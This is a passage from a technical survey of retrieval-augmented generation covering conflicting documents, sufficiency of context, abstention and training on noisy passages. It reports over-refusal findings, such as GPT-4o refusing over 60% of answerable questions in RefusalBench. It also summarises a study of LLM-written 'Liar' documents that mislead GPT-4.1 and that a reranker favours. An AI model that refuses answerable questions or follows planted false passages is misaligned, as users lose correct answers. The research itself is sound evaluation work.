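A simple remedy is to say in the prompt that the documents may disagree. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, tested this on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. They checked 261 flags, found 130 valid, and wrote 253 questions from them, each with two passages that give different answers. In 36% of the questions, the contradiction is implicit. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other says that 1,959 were aboard and 1,195 died, so the reader has to subtract to see that the numbers of survivors differ.

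A reply counted as correct only if it gave both answers, made the contradiction clear and did not favor either side. People graded the replies to 48 of the questions. Telling Llama 3 70B to consider contradictory information raised its score from 10.4% to 43.8%. Most of the gain came from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit ones, it rose from 5.9% to 17.6%. The same instruction raised GPT-4's score only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Swapping the order of the two passages made little difference to any model.

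When Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it found and explained the contradiction in about 88% of cases, so its low score was not mainly a failure to notice the conflict. But after they edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 recognized only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up contradictions in the rest. An instruction to look for conflict therefore also needs testing on documents that agree.

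### Naming the kind of conflict

Cattan and colleagues went further and told the model which kind of conflict to expect. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labeled each question's results, and a third reviewed the labels. They found no conflict for 161 questions, compatible answers that complement each other for 115, conflicting opinions or research for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only 5. The dataset is therefore a weak test of how models handle false documents. The researchers chose questions likely to cause disagreement, so these proportions don't measure how often disagreement occurs in ordinary searches.

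They compared an ordinary prompt with a two-step method, in which the model first labels the conflict and then answers, and with a prompt that supplied the annotators' label. These are the shares of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, that handled the documents appropriately:

| Kind of question | Ordinary prompt | Model's own label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
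| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Almost all of the two-step method's gain came from questions where the documents held conflicting opinions. It improved a net of about 43 replies on those questions and worsened a net of about 6 on questions without a conflict. At these rates, the losses would cancel out the gains if questions without a conflict were more than ten times as common as those with conflicting opinions, which may well be true of a system that mostly answers factual questions.

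The main limitation is labeling, since the best model chose the right label for only 65.3% of questions. Correct labels helped least with outdated or false information, probably because they don't identify which document to trust. The labels mainly changed how replies presented the evidence. On questions with a single right answer, the share of replies containing it stayed at about 90%. A Gemini model graded the replies and agreed with people on 89 of 100 test cases.

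The two-step method raised the share of appropriate replies from 64.5% to 73.5%, averaged over six model configurations. Asking for the label and the answer in one reply raised it to 71.2%, achieving most of the gain without a second call.

### Debate between readers

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, combined several kinds of conflict in one dataset, RAMDocs. It has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the computer scientist and, falsely, 1998 for the player. Another document gives no birth year. A correct reply must include every valid answer and no false one.

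Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which proposes an answer. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, compares the proposals and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The copies then see this summary and may revise their answers. The process ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds. Reading the documents separately keeps three documents about the player from outweighing the only one about the scientist.

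The researchers also tested Astute RAG, which has the model write down what it already knows, groups this with the retrieved passages by consistency, and picks the most reliable answer. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with two other datasets that test false documents and shared names separately:

| Method | FaithEval (false documents) | AmbigDocs (shared names) | RAMDocs (both, plus noise) |
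|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |

MADAM-RAG did best in every column, but on RAMDocs it beat the ordinary prompt by only nine questions in 500. Qwen2.5 72B improved more there, from 20.6% to 26.4%. The debate may also be less important than the name suggests. On FaithEval, a single round of separate reading and aggregation scored 37.8%, so about two thirds of the gain over the ordinary prompt came before any reader revised an answer.

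MADAM-RAG is still vulnerable to repeated errors. Its accuracy, like that of the other methods, fell when Wang and colleagues increased the number of documents supporting a false answer from one to three, although it remained the highest.

### One good document among bad ones

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured how far one reliable document can offset a harmful one. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, all with established yes-or-no answers. Human assessors had labeled web documents as helpful or harmful. The researchers added false documents written by a language model, of which the "Liar" type, written from scratch to support the wrong answer, did the most damage. These are results for GPT-4.1 on the 27 general questions, phrased so that they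 leaned toward the correct answer:

| Documents in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% |
| One Liar document | 1.7% |
| Helpful document, then Liar document | 39.1% |
| Liar document, then helpful document | 45.0% |

Adding one helpful document restored 41% to 48% of the accuracy lost to the Liar document, but the model still did much worse than with no documents. The margins of error for the two document orders overlap, so the order may not matter. GPT-5, tested only with single documents, was no more resistant. With neutrally worded questions and one Liar document, it answered 2.6% correctly, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1.

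The proportions mattered more in larger prompts. GPT-4.1 was right almost every time with eight helpful passages and two harmful ones, but it answered only 4% of the general questions correctly with eight Liar passages and two helpful ones. The larger group came first in both cases, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the proportions from that of order.

The false documents written by the language model made up 77% of the collection for the general questions, but about 94% of the top ten passages after a reranker was applied. GPT-4.1 then answered 13% of the neutrally worded questions correctly. The collection held six of these false documents for every helpful one, far more than most real collections would, but the result shows that a reranker can favor false text. A medical system therefore needs to control which sources enter its collection and can't rely on the model to recognize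 the one good passage.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in how much computation they need and in the new errors they introduce:

| Remedy | Extra work for each question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the kind of conflict | One more call, or a longer reply | Wrong labels and invented conflicts |
| Debate | About 20 calls for five or six documents over three rounds | High cost for a small gain on mixed conflicts |
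| Grouping passages by claim | At least one call to extract and compare claims | Merging claims about different things |
| Reporting the disagreement | A longer reply | Leaving the user to settle a simple error |

Grouping means listing each claim once, with its sources beside it. Schuster and colleagues' third layout did this and nearly removed the effect of repetition. Telling models to ignore repetition was less effective, although further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked well for one small model. Grouping can do harm if the system then keeps only one group, as Astute RAG does. With GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG scored 15.0% on AmbigDocs, compared with 51.5% for the ordinary prompt, probably because it discarded valid answers about other people or things with the same name.

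*ConflictRAG* (2026) includes a baseline that takes less computation and answers from the top-ranked passage alone. This removes the contradiction from the prompt, but the answer then depends on which passage the reranker puts first, and the user isn't told that the documents disagree.

A sensible start for most systems is to group the claims and keep the source and date of each. The prompt can then include instructions to prefer a newer figure when the fact has changed, to separate people or things with the same name, and to answer plainly when the passages agree. If the conflict remains unresolved, the reply should give both answers with their sources, such as "The council minutes say 1931, but a guidebook says 1932." Debate is easier to justify when mistakes have serious consequences and users can wait, because three rounds require at least six sequential model calls, even if all the readers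 run in parallel.

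## Recognizing when the documents do not contain the answer

If the archive had no passage dating the second bridge, a search would still return the passages about the first bridge, the stone piers and the pottery. None of these answers the question, even though they don't contradict one another, so the model should abstain unless it learned the year in training. To test whether a model abstains when it should, a builder first needs a way to tell whether the supplied text contains enough information to answer the question.

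### What counts as sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of sufficient context, meaning text that allows a plausible and definite answer. A plausible answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. The passage on the stone piers is relevant but not sufficient. Testing for entailment means checking whether the text supports a known answer, whereas testing for sufficiency requires only the question and the text, so a live system can do it for questions nobody has answered yet.

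The definition is easiest to understand from difficult cases. The first three come from Joren and colleagues:

| Question | Supplied text | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York. | No, because nothing links her birthplace to his |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball. Mia from California plays volleyball. | Yes, because the text separates the two people and answers for each |
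| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. | No, because there is also a Paris in Texas |
| When did the second bridge open? | It opened in 1932 (which is false). | Yes, because the text gives a definite year |
| When did the second bridge open? | One passage gives 1931 and another gives 1932. | No, because the text is contradictory |

The facts needed for an answer may be spread over several passages. The first context would become sufficient if it also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In the last two rows, adding a true passage to a false one turns a sufficient context into an insufficient one. A context labeled sufficient can therefore still contain false passages.

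### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, label whether each context was sufficient to answer the question. Their prompt defines sufficient context, gives one example, and has the model list the smaller questions it must settle, answer them, and then decide. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 87.8% for FLAMe, a cheaper rating model with 24 billion parameters. The published FLAMe prompt swaps the definitions of the two labels, so it needs correcting before reuse.

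The Gemini rater labeled 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions as having insufficient context. This is surprising because the sample came from the subset of MuSiQue designated as answerable from the supplied paragraphs. Part of the 55.4% may be rater error, since the 115 test cases came from other datasets and the rater's 93% accuracy on them may not hold for MuSiQue's long chains of facts.

A retriever's or reranker's relevance score is a poor substitute for such a rater. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how often a score ranks an answerable question above an unanswerable one on the same topic, where chance is 50%. On SQuAD, a reranker scored 63% and a small question-answering model trained on SQuAD scored 86%. On web searches, the reranker, which had been trained on such searches, scored 83% and the question-answering model 70%. A score that works on one collection therefore needs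 to be tested again on another.

Judging passages one at a time also works less well when a question needs more than one of them. In *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), a model's ranking score for separating good evidence from bad on HotpotQA was 0.664 when it scored passages separately and 0.881 when it read both needed passages together. FLAMe has the same weakness in Joren and colleagues' work, because they had to split the input into 1,600-token pieces and counted a context as sufficient only if at least one piece was sufficient on its own.

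Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a faster rater that adds up three scores. One measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, another whether any passage offers an answer, and the third comes from a small language model that reads all the passages together. Averaged over six datasets, the rater ranked the sufficient context above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same task. It takes 36.5 milliseconds and runs before the answering model does.

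### Right answers from insufficient context

The larger models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with contexts that the rater labeled insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from parametric knowledge, but they found other reasons too. Some questions were yes-or-no, and guessing gets half of those right. Sometimes the context contained part of the necessary information and the model supplied the rest. For one question, the context listed a film's actresses, but which of them had appeared in the series *Married... with Children* had to come from the model's parametric knowledge. In other cases the rater was wrong and the context was sufficient.

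The share of correct answers was much lower on the 115 questions that people had labeled. When the context for these questions was insufficient, GPT-4o answered 23.1% correctly and the other four models 8% to 10%. How often a model answers correctly without sufficient context therefore depends heavily on the questions, and probably also on the rater's mistakes.

### How a missed passage becomes a confident wrong answer

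When the search misses the answer, the passages it returns are usually still on the subject. They can make the model less likely to abstain, which is what the distracting effect measures, and the model may then copy a similar but wrong answer from them, such as the year 1887. This answer looks well supported because it comes from a real passage and the model may repeat it each time it is asked.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked questions about features added to the game *Minecraft* after their document collection ended. When asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained after one search, but after searching further it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

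The best-known evidence that retrieval reduces abstention, from Joren and colleagues, is weaker than it looks because most of the reduction was desirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of FreshQA questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Abstaining without documents was reasonable because the answers to FreshQA questions change over time. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model relying on them alone should abstain on only 22.6%.

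The harm is clear when cases with insufficient documents are counted separately. In such cases, on questions labeled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained 50.0% of the time and answered wrongly 40.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues also cite Joren's finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

Retrieval can also raise abstention. On the 300 unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, the average abstention rate across 40 model configurations rose from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% with five passages. These models rarely abstained without documents, so retrieval had little room to lower the rate. Instructions also affect abstention. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the context abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. In *MuninAI* (2026), a test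 on research abstracts, retrieval raised Qwen3.6's abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% and made its overall results worse.

In *DeclineCraft*, however, models tended to abstain less when given more related text. Increasing the number of passages from five to ten lowered the average abstention rate of 11 models from 56.8% to 51.7%. Removing the background story from each question, which had caused related but useless passages to be retrieved, raised the average rate of 10 models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

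### Dividing the errors between search and answering

Sufficiency labels let a builder see which part of the system to repair. Here are 100 invented questions, sorted by whether the supplied text was sufficient and by what the model did:

| Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 58 | 4 | 8 | 70 |
| Insufficient | 8 | 9 | 13 | 30 |
| All | 66 | 13 | 21 | 100 |

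In the first row, the model had enough text to answer but gave 8 wrong answers and abstained needlessly 4 times. Better search would not fix these 12 failures. The 13 wrong answers in the second row occurred because the search failed to supply the answer and the model then failed to abstain.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much each repair would help. If the search supplied sufficient text for the other 30 questions, and the model did as well on them as on the first 70, it would answer about 25 of them correctly instead of 8, a gain of 17. A better answering model would add at most 12 correct answers. The estimate for search is probably too high, because questions whose answers are hard to find tend to be hard to answer. Perfect abstention would add no correct answers but remove 13 wrong ones.

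Three manual checks make the division more reliable. For insufficient cases, the builder should search the whole collection for the answer, because a retriever can't find an answer the collection doesn't contain. For wrong answers with sufficient context, the builder should compare the reply with the text, because the model may have repeated a false statement from a document. The builder should also check the labels, because a rater that is right 93% of the time mislabels about 7 questions in 100, which is more than the difference of 5 between the two repairs.

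### Selective answering

The simplest way to use the labels is to abstain whenever the context is labeled insufficient. In the example, this would cut wrong answers from 21 to 8 but also lose 8 correct ones. A stricter rater would increase this loss. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) labeled 31.6% of sufficient contexts insufficient, so a system that always followed its labels would decline nearly a third of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

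Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's own confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model repeatedly whether each was correct. For hosted models, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic model then estimates the chance that the answer is right:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and the weights come from questions with known answers. The system answers only if $\hat p$ exceeds a threshold. With invented weights of −2, 3 and 1.5, an answer with confidence 0.8 has a $\hat p$ of 0.87 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't. At confidence 0.4, the values are 0.67 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects only the answer with confidence 0.4 and insufficient context.

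Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually raises accuracy on the questions still answered. Suppose that in the example a threshold lets through 57 correct and 5 wrong answers with sufficient context, and 6 correct and 3 wrong without it, for a total of 63 correct and 8 wrong. The simple rule also gives 8 wrong answers, but only 58 correct ones.

The right threshold depends on what errors cost. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, answering pays when

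$$\hat p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If one wrong answer from a medical system does as much harm as four right answers do good, the system should answer only when the estimated probability that its answer is right is at least 0.8. This threshold works only if the estimates are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored near 0.8 are right.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. For the same model on MuSiQue, the label had a fitted weight of zero and did not improve accuracy. Gemma answered only 18.4% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so low confidence already identified most of its errors.

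### Combining an instruction with a gate

A builder can also combine an instruction to abstain with a separate check that blocks weak answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested such a gate. It averages three measures: how far repeated answers agree ($A$), how stable the answer is when the question is reworded ($P$), and how many of the answer's words appear in the context ($C$). It blocks the answer when

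$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

Of 50 items, GPT-4o answered 18% wrongly with the gate alone and none wrongly with the instruction alone or with both. The gate was weak on conflicting evidence, where it let through wrong answers on 70% of items. The model had picked one side and kept to it, so its answers were consistent and used words from the context.

The gate helped more with GPT-3.5-turbo, which didn't always follow the instruction. On 100 questions with no documents, the model abstained 62% of the time with the instruction alone, and the gate raised this to 100%. However, $C$ is zero when there is no context, so blocking was easy in this test. The models are old and the test is small, but the results suggest that a gate is useful mainly when a model doesn't follow instructions reliably.

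### Separating missing evidence from misleading evidence

Neither method specifies what the system should do after it declines. Won and colleagues respond differently to two kinds of failure: unanswerable document sets, which lack the evidence, and distracted sets, in which a good document appears beside one that contradicts or obscures it. A small classifier, the Sieve, reads the question and documents and rejects distracted sets before the answering model runs. The answering model, the Sage, is Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to answer or report that the evidence is missing.

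On MedQA, a set of medical questions, this method reduced wrong answers from 319 to 140 in 491 cases, compared with a single model trained to abstain. On questions that the documents did answer, it replied less often (86.2% instead of 91.4%), and a smaller share of those replies was correct (46.0% instead of 50.9%). It was also up to twice as fast, because rejected document sets never reach the larger model.

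The headline accuracy is harder to interpret because Won and colleagues count abstention as the only right response to a distracted set, so a model that finds the true answer despite the distractor gets no credit. Abstaining was right in 76% of the MedQA cases, so if either kind of abstention counts, a system that never answered would beat the 68.2% that Sieve and Sage scored. Their other main measure doesn't have this flaw because it weights the three kinds of document set equally. On that measure, the method scored 0.766 and the single model scored 0.367.

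The more useful result may be how the system handled rejected sets. When the Sieve flagged a set, the system removed each of its five documents in turn, checked the rest again, and passed a clean set to the Sage. Accuracy on 113 flagged cases from one dataset was 86.7% with this method and 71.6% when the system escalated them instead. When evidence is missing, the natural response is to search again. All the misleading documents in these tests were artificial, and the Sieve needed labeled examples from each new field, though fewer than 200.

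### Predicting whether retrieval will help

When the documents are insufficient, the model may still know the answer, so a system can also discard them and answer from memory. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict when that is better. They defined the gain from retrieval as

$$\text{Gain} = \log\frac{Q_{\text{with}} + \epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}} + \epsilon}$$

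where $Q$ is the quality of the answer with or without documents and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On HotpotQA, more than 30% of questions had a negative gain.

The wording of the question alone barely predicted the gain from adding documents, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1. A trained model that also used the passages mostly reached 0.2 to 0.5. Comparing the finished answers with and without documents worked best, at up to 0.89, but requires generating both answers. Internal Prober, which needs less computation, predicts the gain from the answering model's internal state before the model writes anything, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.61.

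Dado and colleagues then used Internal Prober to decide when Falcon 3 10B should use BM25 results. The average score given by a judge model rose from 0.477 to about 0.50 on Natural Questions and from 0.764 to 0.782 on TriviaQA, roughly 30% of the gain that perfect choices would bring. On HotpotQA it barely changed. The benefit was generally smaller with a better retriever. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can't help when the answers with and without retrieval are both wrong.

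### Fine-tuning models to abstain

Training a model to say "I don't know" seems more direct than adding a gate, but the first attempts disappointed. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" in two versions:

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
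| "I don't know" in random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" in insufficient examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Every fine-tuned version abstained less than the original model, which the mixture of training examples may explain. If the training questions resembled the test questions, about 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient context. Only 400 of those got the new answer, so the other 700 would still have trained the model to answer without evidence.

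More recent methods choose the examples more carefully. *ERA* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model can answer them without the documents and whether the documents contain the answer, and penalizes abstention if either is true. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) shows the model the same question with more and more evidence, so that it learns to abstain until the last needed fact appears.

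Training can make models abstain more, but often on answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to answer only from documents. It abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained to abstain showed a similar tradeoff. Chen and colleagues argue that training on outcomes teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge rather than whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. The training must also be repeated for each new model.

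### How often current models abstain

*DeclineCraft* is the broadest recent comparison, covering 27 models. Thakur and colleagues count a reply as correct abstention only if it states that the model lacks the information. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would therefore give 0 points. The item was newer than the documents, and the correct figure is 4. Such a denial is a serious error for a system whose documents are out of date, because the user may well know that the item exists.

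These are some of the results, with repeated search allowing up to two further rounds:

| Model | Abstained, no documents | Abstained, one search | Abstained, repeated search | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
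| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 99.9% |

Gemma 4 31B abstained on most unanswerable questions and still attempted nearly all the others. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted whether it would do both, although larger models answered more accurately. Repeated searching lowered the average abstention rate by 10 points and raised answer accuracy by less than 1 point. The test covered one game's wiki and included no Anthropic models and none of the largest models from OpenAI or Google.

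Other tests also found large differences between models. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions, and refused up to 29.7% of questions with sufficient context. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, when given a single document, rarely answered when it should have refused, but also refused over 60% of answerable questions. The best model with one document refused correctly 73.0% of the time, and the best with several documents did so 47.4% of the time. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right reason, so these scores understate how often models noticed a problem.

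Builders who write their own tests need realistic unanswerable questions, because pairing documents with unrelated questions makes the test too easy. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words identified the answerable question 99.3% of the time when the unanswerable one was unrelated to the passage, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written it about the same passage. A better method is to take real user questions and temporarily remove from the index every passage that answers them. The search then returns the same near misses that users would get if the collection lacked the answer.

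## Training models on noisy documents

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, and also to answer correctly from a prompt that contains bad passages. Yoran and colleagues thought this training was necessary because language models learn from ordinary text, where questions don't follow search results. Accuracy usually rises after such training. The model may be reading the passages better, but it may also be relying more on parametric knowledge or have learned the answer style used in the test.

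### Building a training example

A training example consists of a question $q$, a set of passages $P$ and the correct answer. Training changes the model so that the answer becomes more probable, by lowering the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, P, a_{<t})$$

where $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer and $a_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss contains no information about which passage to use. The model picks up whatever habit makes the training answers more probable, and that depends on the passages. Suppose the answer is "1931", the year the second bridge opened:

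| Passages in the example | Habit that makes "1931" more probable |
|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | Copy the date |
| Gold and random passages | Find the passage about bridges and copy its date |
| Gold passage and distractors | Check which bridge each date belongs to |
| Distractors alone | Ignore the passages and answer from memory |

If every training example has a gold passage, the model is never trained on failed searches and may learn that some passage always holds the answer. Training only on examples without a gold passage doesn't teach the model to use the passages at all.

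Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, trained Llama 3 8B with one passage per question and tested it with five search results on four question sets. When the training passage was the top search result, which sometimes lacks the answer, the model's answers exactly matched the reference 49.2% of the time on average. Training only on gold passages gave 41.4%, but with fewer examples, because questions for which the search found no gold passage were dropped. Keeping those questions and using their top result gave 46.0%. When every passage came from another question's search, the model scored 45.9%. The untrained model scored 34.8%, so training with irrelevant passages still added 11 points, probably because the model learned to give short answers.

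Examples with only distractors can also teach a model to guess, because they may train it to produce an answer it never learned, such as a date. Yoran and colleagues removed questions that a much larger model, code-davinci-002, could not answer from memory. This reduces the problem, but a model with 13 billion parameters can't answer every question that one with 175 billion can. The alternative is to make abstention the correct answer when an example contains only distractors.

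### A thousand mixed examples

In 2023, Yoran and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with one passage, equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Training took no more than a few hours. Given the top result, the trained model answered 45.7% of test questions correctly, while Llama 2 70B without this training reached at most 42.4%.

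They also trained versions on two sets of questions that need several facts, and compared the mixture with two simpler kinds of training. These are its average advantages over the three sets, in points:

| Passage at test time | Over training without passages | Over training with top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

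The mixture's only clear advantage over training on top results came when the test passage was random. Top results already include some failed searches, so they may provide enough variety for ordinary use. With random passages, the model trained on the mixture did about as well as a model trained and tested without passages, as the second condition for a robust system requires.

### Forty passages and relevance labels

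Jin and colleagues trained models on much longer prompts. They used 50,000 examples from four tasks (factual questions, conversation, fact checking and exam questions), and each example included the first 40 results from the embedding retriever e5.

The first method trains the model to write only the answer. The second trains it to write a paragraph before answering that names the relevant passages and explains how they lead to the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the correct answers and wrote these paragraphs for the training data.

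They tested the first method on Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, using nine datasets not used in training. Given the same passages, the trained models consistently did better than the ordinary chat versions, and their accuracy declined less as the number of passages grew. The second method improved results further but made every reply longer.

It is hard to tell how much of this is resistance to noise, partly because the chat versions had no practice with the required answer style. Jin and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers without passages, but tested them without passages too, so this comparison includes the benefit of having documents. The second method may also train recall, because Gemini was instructed to explain the answer from its own knowledge whenever no passage supported it.

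In tests on Gemma 2 9B, a mixture of the four tasks prepared the model for HotpotQA better than the same number of examples from any one task. Training on results from both BM25 and e5 worked better than using either alone, even when the test used a third retriever. Training with 40 passages also beat training with 10, 20 or a varying number, however many passages the model received at test time. In Ding and colleagues' tests, training with three randomly chosen search results instead of one improved Llama 2 7B (from 41.1% to 43.8%) but made Llama 3 8B slightly worse (from 48.3% to 47.0%).

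Someone building a system for a single document collection may not need a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Jin and colleagues describe RAFT, a 2024 method, as training a model to answer "open-book" questions within one domain. For the town archive, that would mean training the model on questions about the archive, together with passages from it.

### Training on the hardest distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether passages that are more distracting make better training material. They built three training sets from the same 800 Natural Questions items, with five passages per question. The first used the top five search results, and the second used the top five after reranking. In the third, called "hard", half the examples had one gold passage and the four most distracting passages they could find or generate, and the other half had five distractors and no gold passage. The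 training target was always the correct answer.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, separated by whether the test prompt contained a gold passage:

| Training passages | TriviaQA, no gold | TriviaQA, gold | TriviaQA, all | Natural Questions, no gold | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.8% | 86.4% | 73.5% | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
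| Search results | 56.8% | 87.1% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Reranked results | 58.4% | 87.5% | 79.4% | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard set | 68.9% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

The hard set raised accuracy by 8.5 points on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data. Judging from the scores, about 28% of the test prompts had no gold passage, and those prompts account for about 8.1 points of that gain. On Natural Questions, accuracy with the hard set was 12.1 points higher than with reranked results when the prompt had no gold passage, but 3.4 points lower when it had one.

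The better training set therefore depends on how often the search finds a gold passage. At the Natural Questions rates, the two sets would tie if 78% of prompts contained one, and reranked results would be better above that. The overall scores also somewhat favor the hard set, because a third of the test prompts had passages chosen the same way, though Amiraz and colleagues report large gains on prompts without a gold passage in all three thirds of the test.

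### Better reading or more recall

When no passage contains the answer, a model has to rely mostly on its parametric knowledge to answer correctly. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that training on hard distractors keeps such passages from overriding this knowledge, which would be real robustness. But the model would get the same scores if it had learned to rely less on all passages, and the 3.4-point loss on Natural Questions fits that explanation. The untrained model might also have declined to answer many of these questions, in which case training made it attempt more of them. The results count only correct answers, so they don't show how many of the new attempts were wrong.

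The difference matters most for private documents. A model that learned to rely on memory would improve on TriviaQA but not on questions about a town archive, where it might start to guess dates.

Four tests, run before and after training, would help to separate the two:

| Test | If the model reads better | If it relies more on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, no passages | Little change | More correct answers, if it also attempts more |
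| Gold passage with the answer changed | Follows the passage at least as often | Gives the original answer more often |
| Facts it can't know, gold passage and distractors | More correct answers | No gain, or a loss |
| Facts it can't know, distractors alone | Abstains at least as often | More wrong guesses |

Tan and colleagues used the second test in PRGB. The third test is the most relevant to a private collection, because memory can't contribute to the score. A model could improve in both ways, so the builder needs all the results.

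### Do stronger models need elaborate training?

Ding and colleagues argue that the choice of training passages matters less as models improve. They also tested two training methods that compare losses across different sets of passages for the same question. If $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of these losses, the first method, RAAT, minimizes

$$L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

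so it works on the worst case and penalizes the gap between the worst and the best. The second, IRM, adds up the average losses $R_e$ for the different kinds of passage and penalizes their variance:

$$\sum_e R_e + \beta\,\text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

The weights $w$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each penalty. The following averages cover all the training methods tested on each model:

| Model | Untrained | Worst method | Best method | Gap in points |
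|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 41.4% | 49.2% | 7.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.2% | 40.0% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0% | 38.4% | 41.3% | 2.9 |

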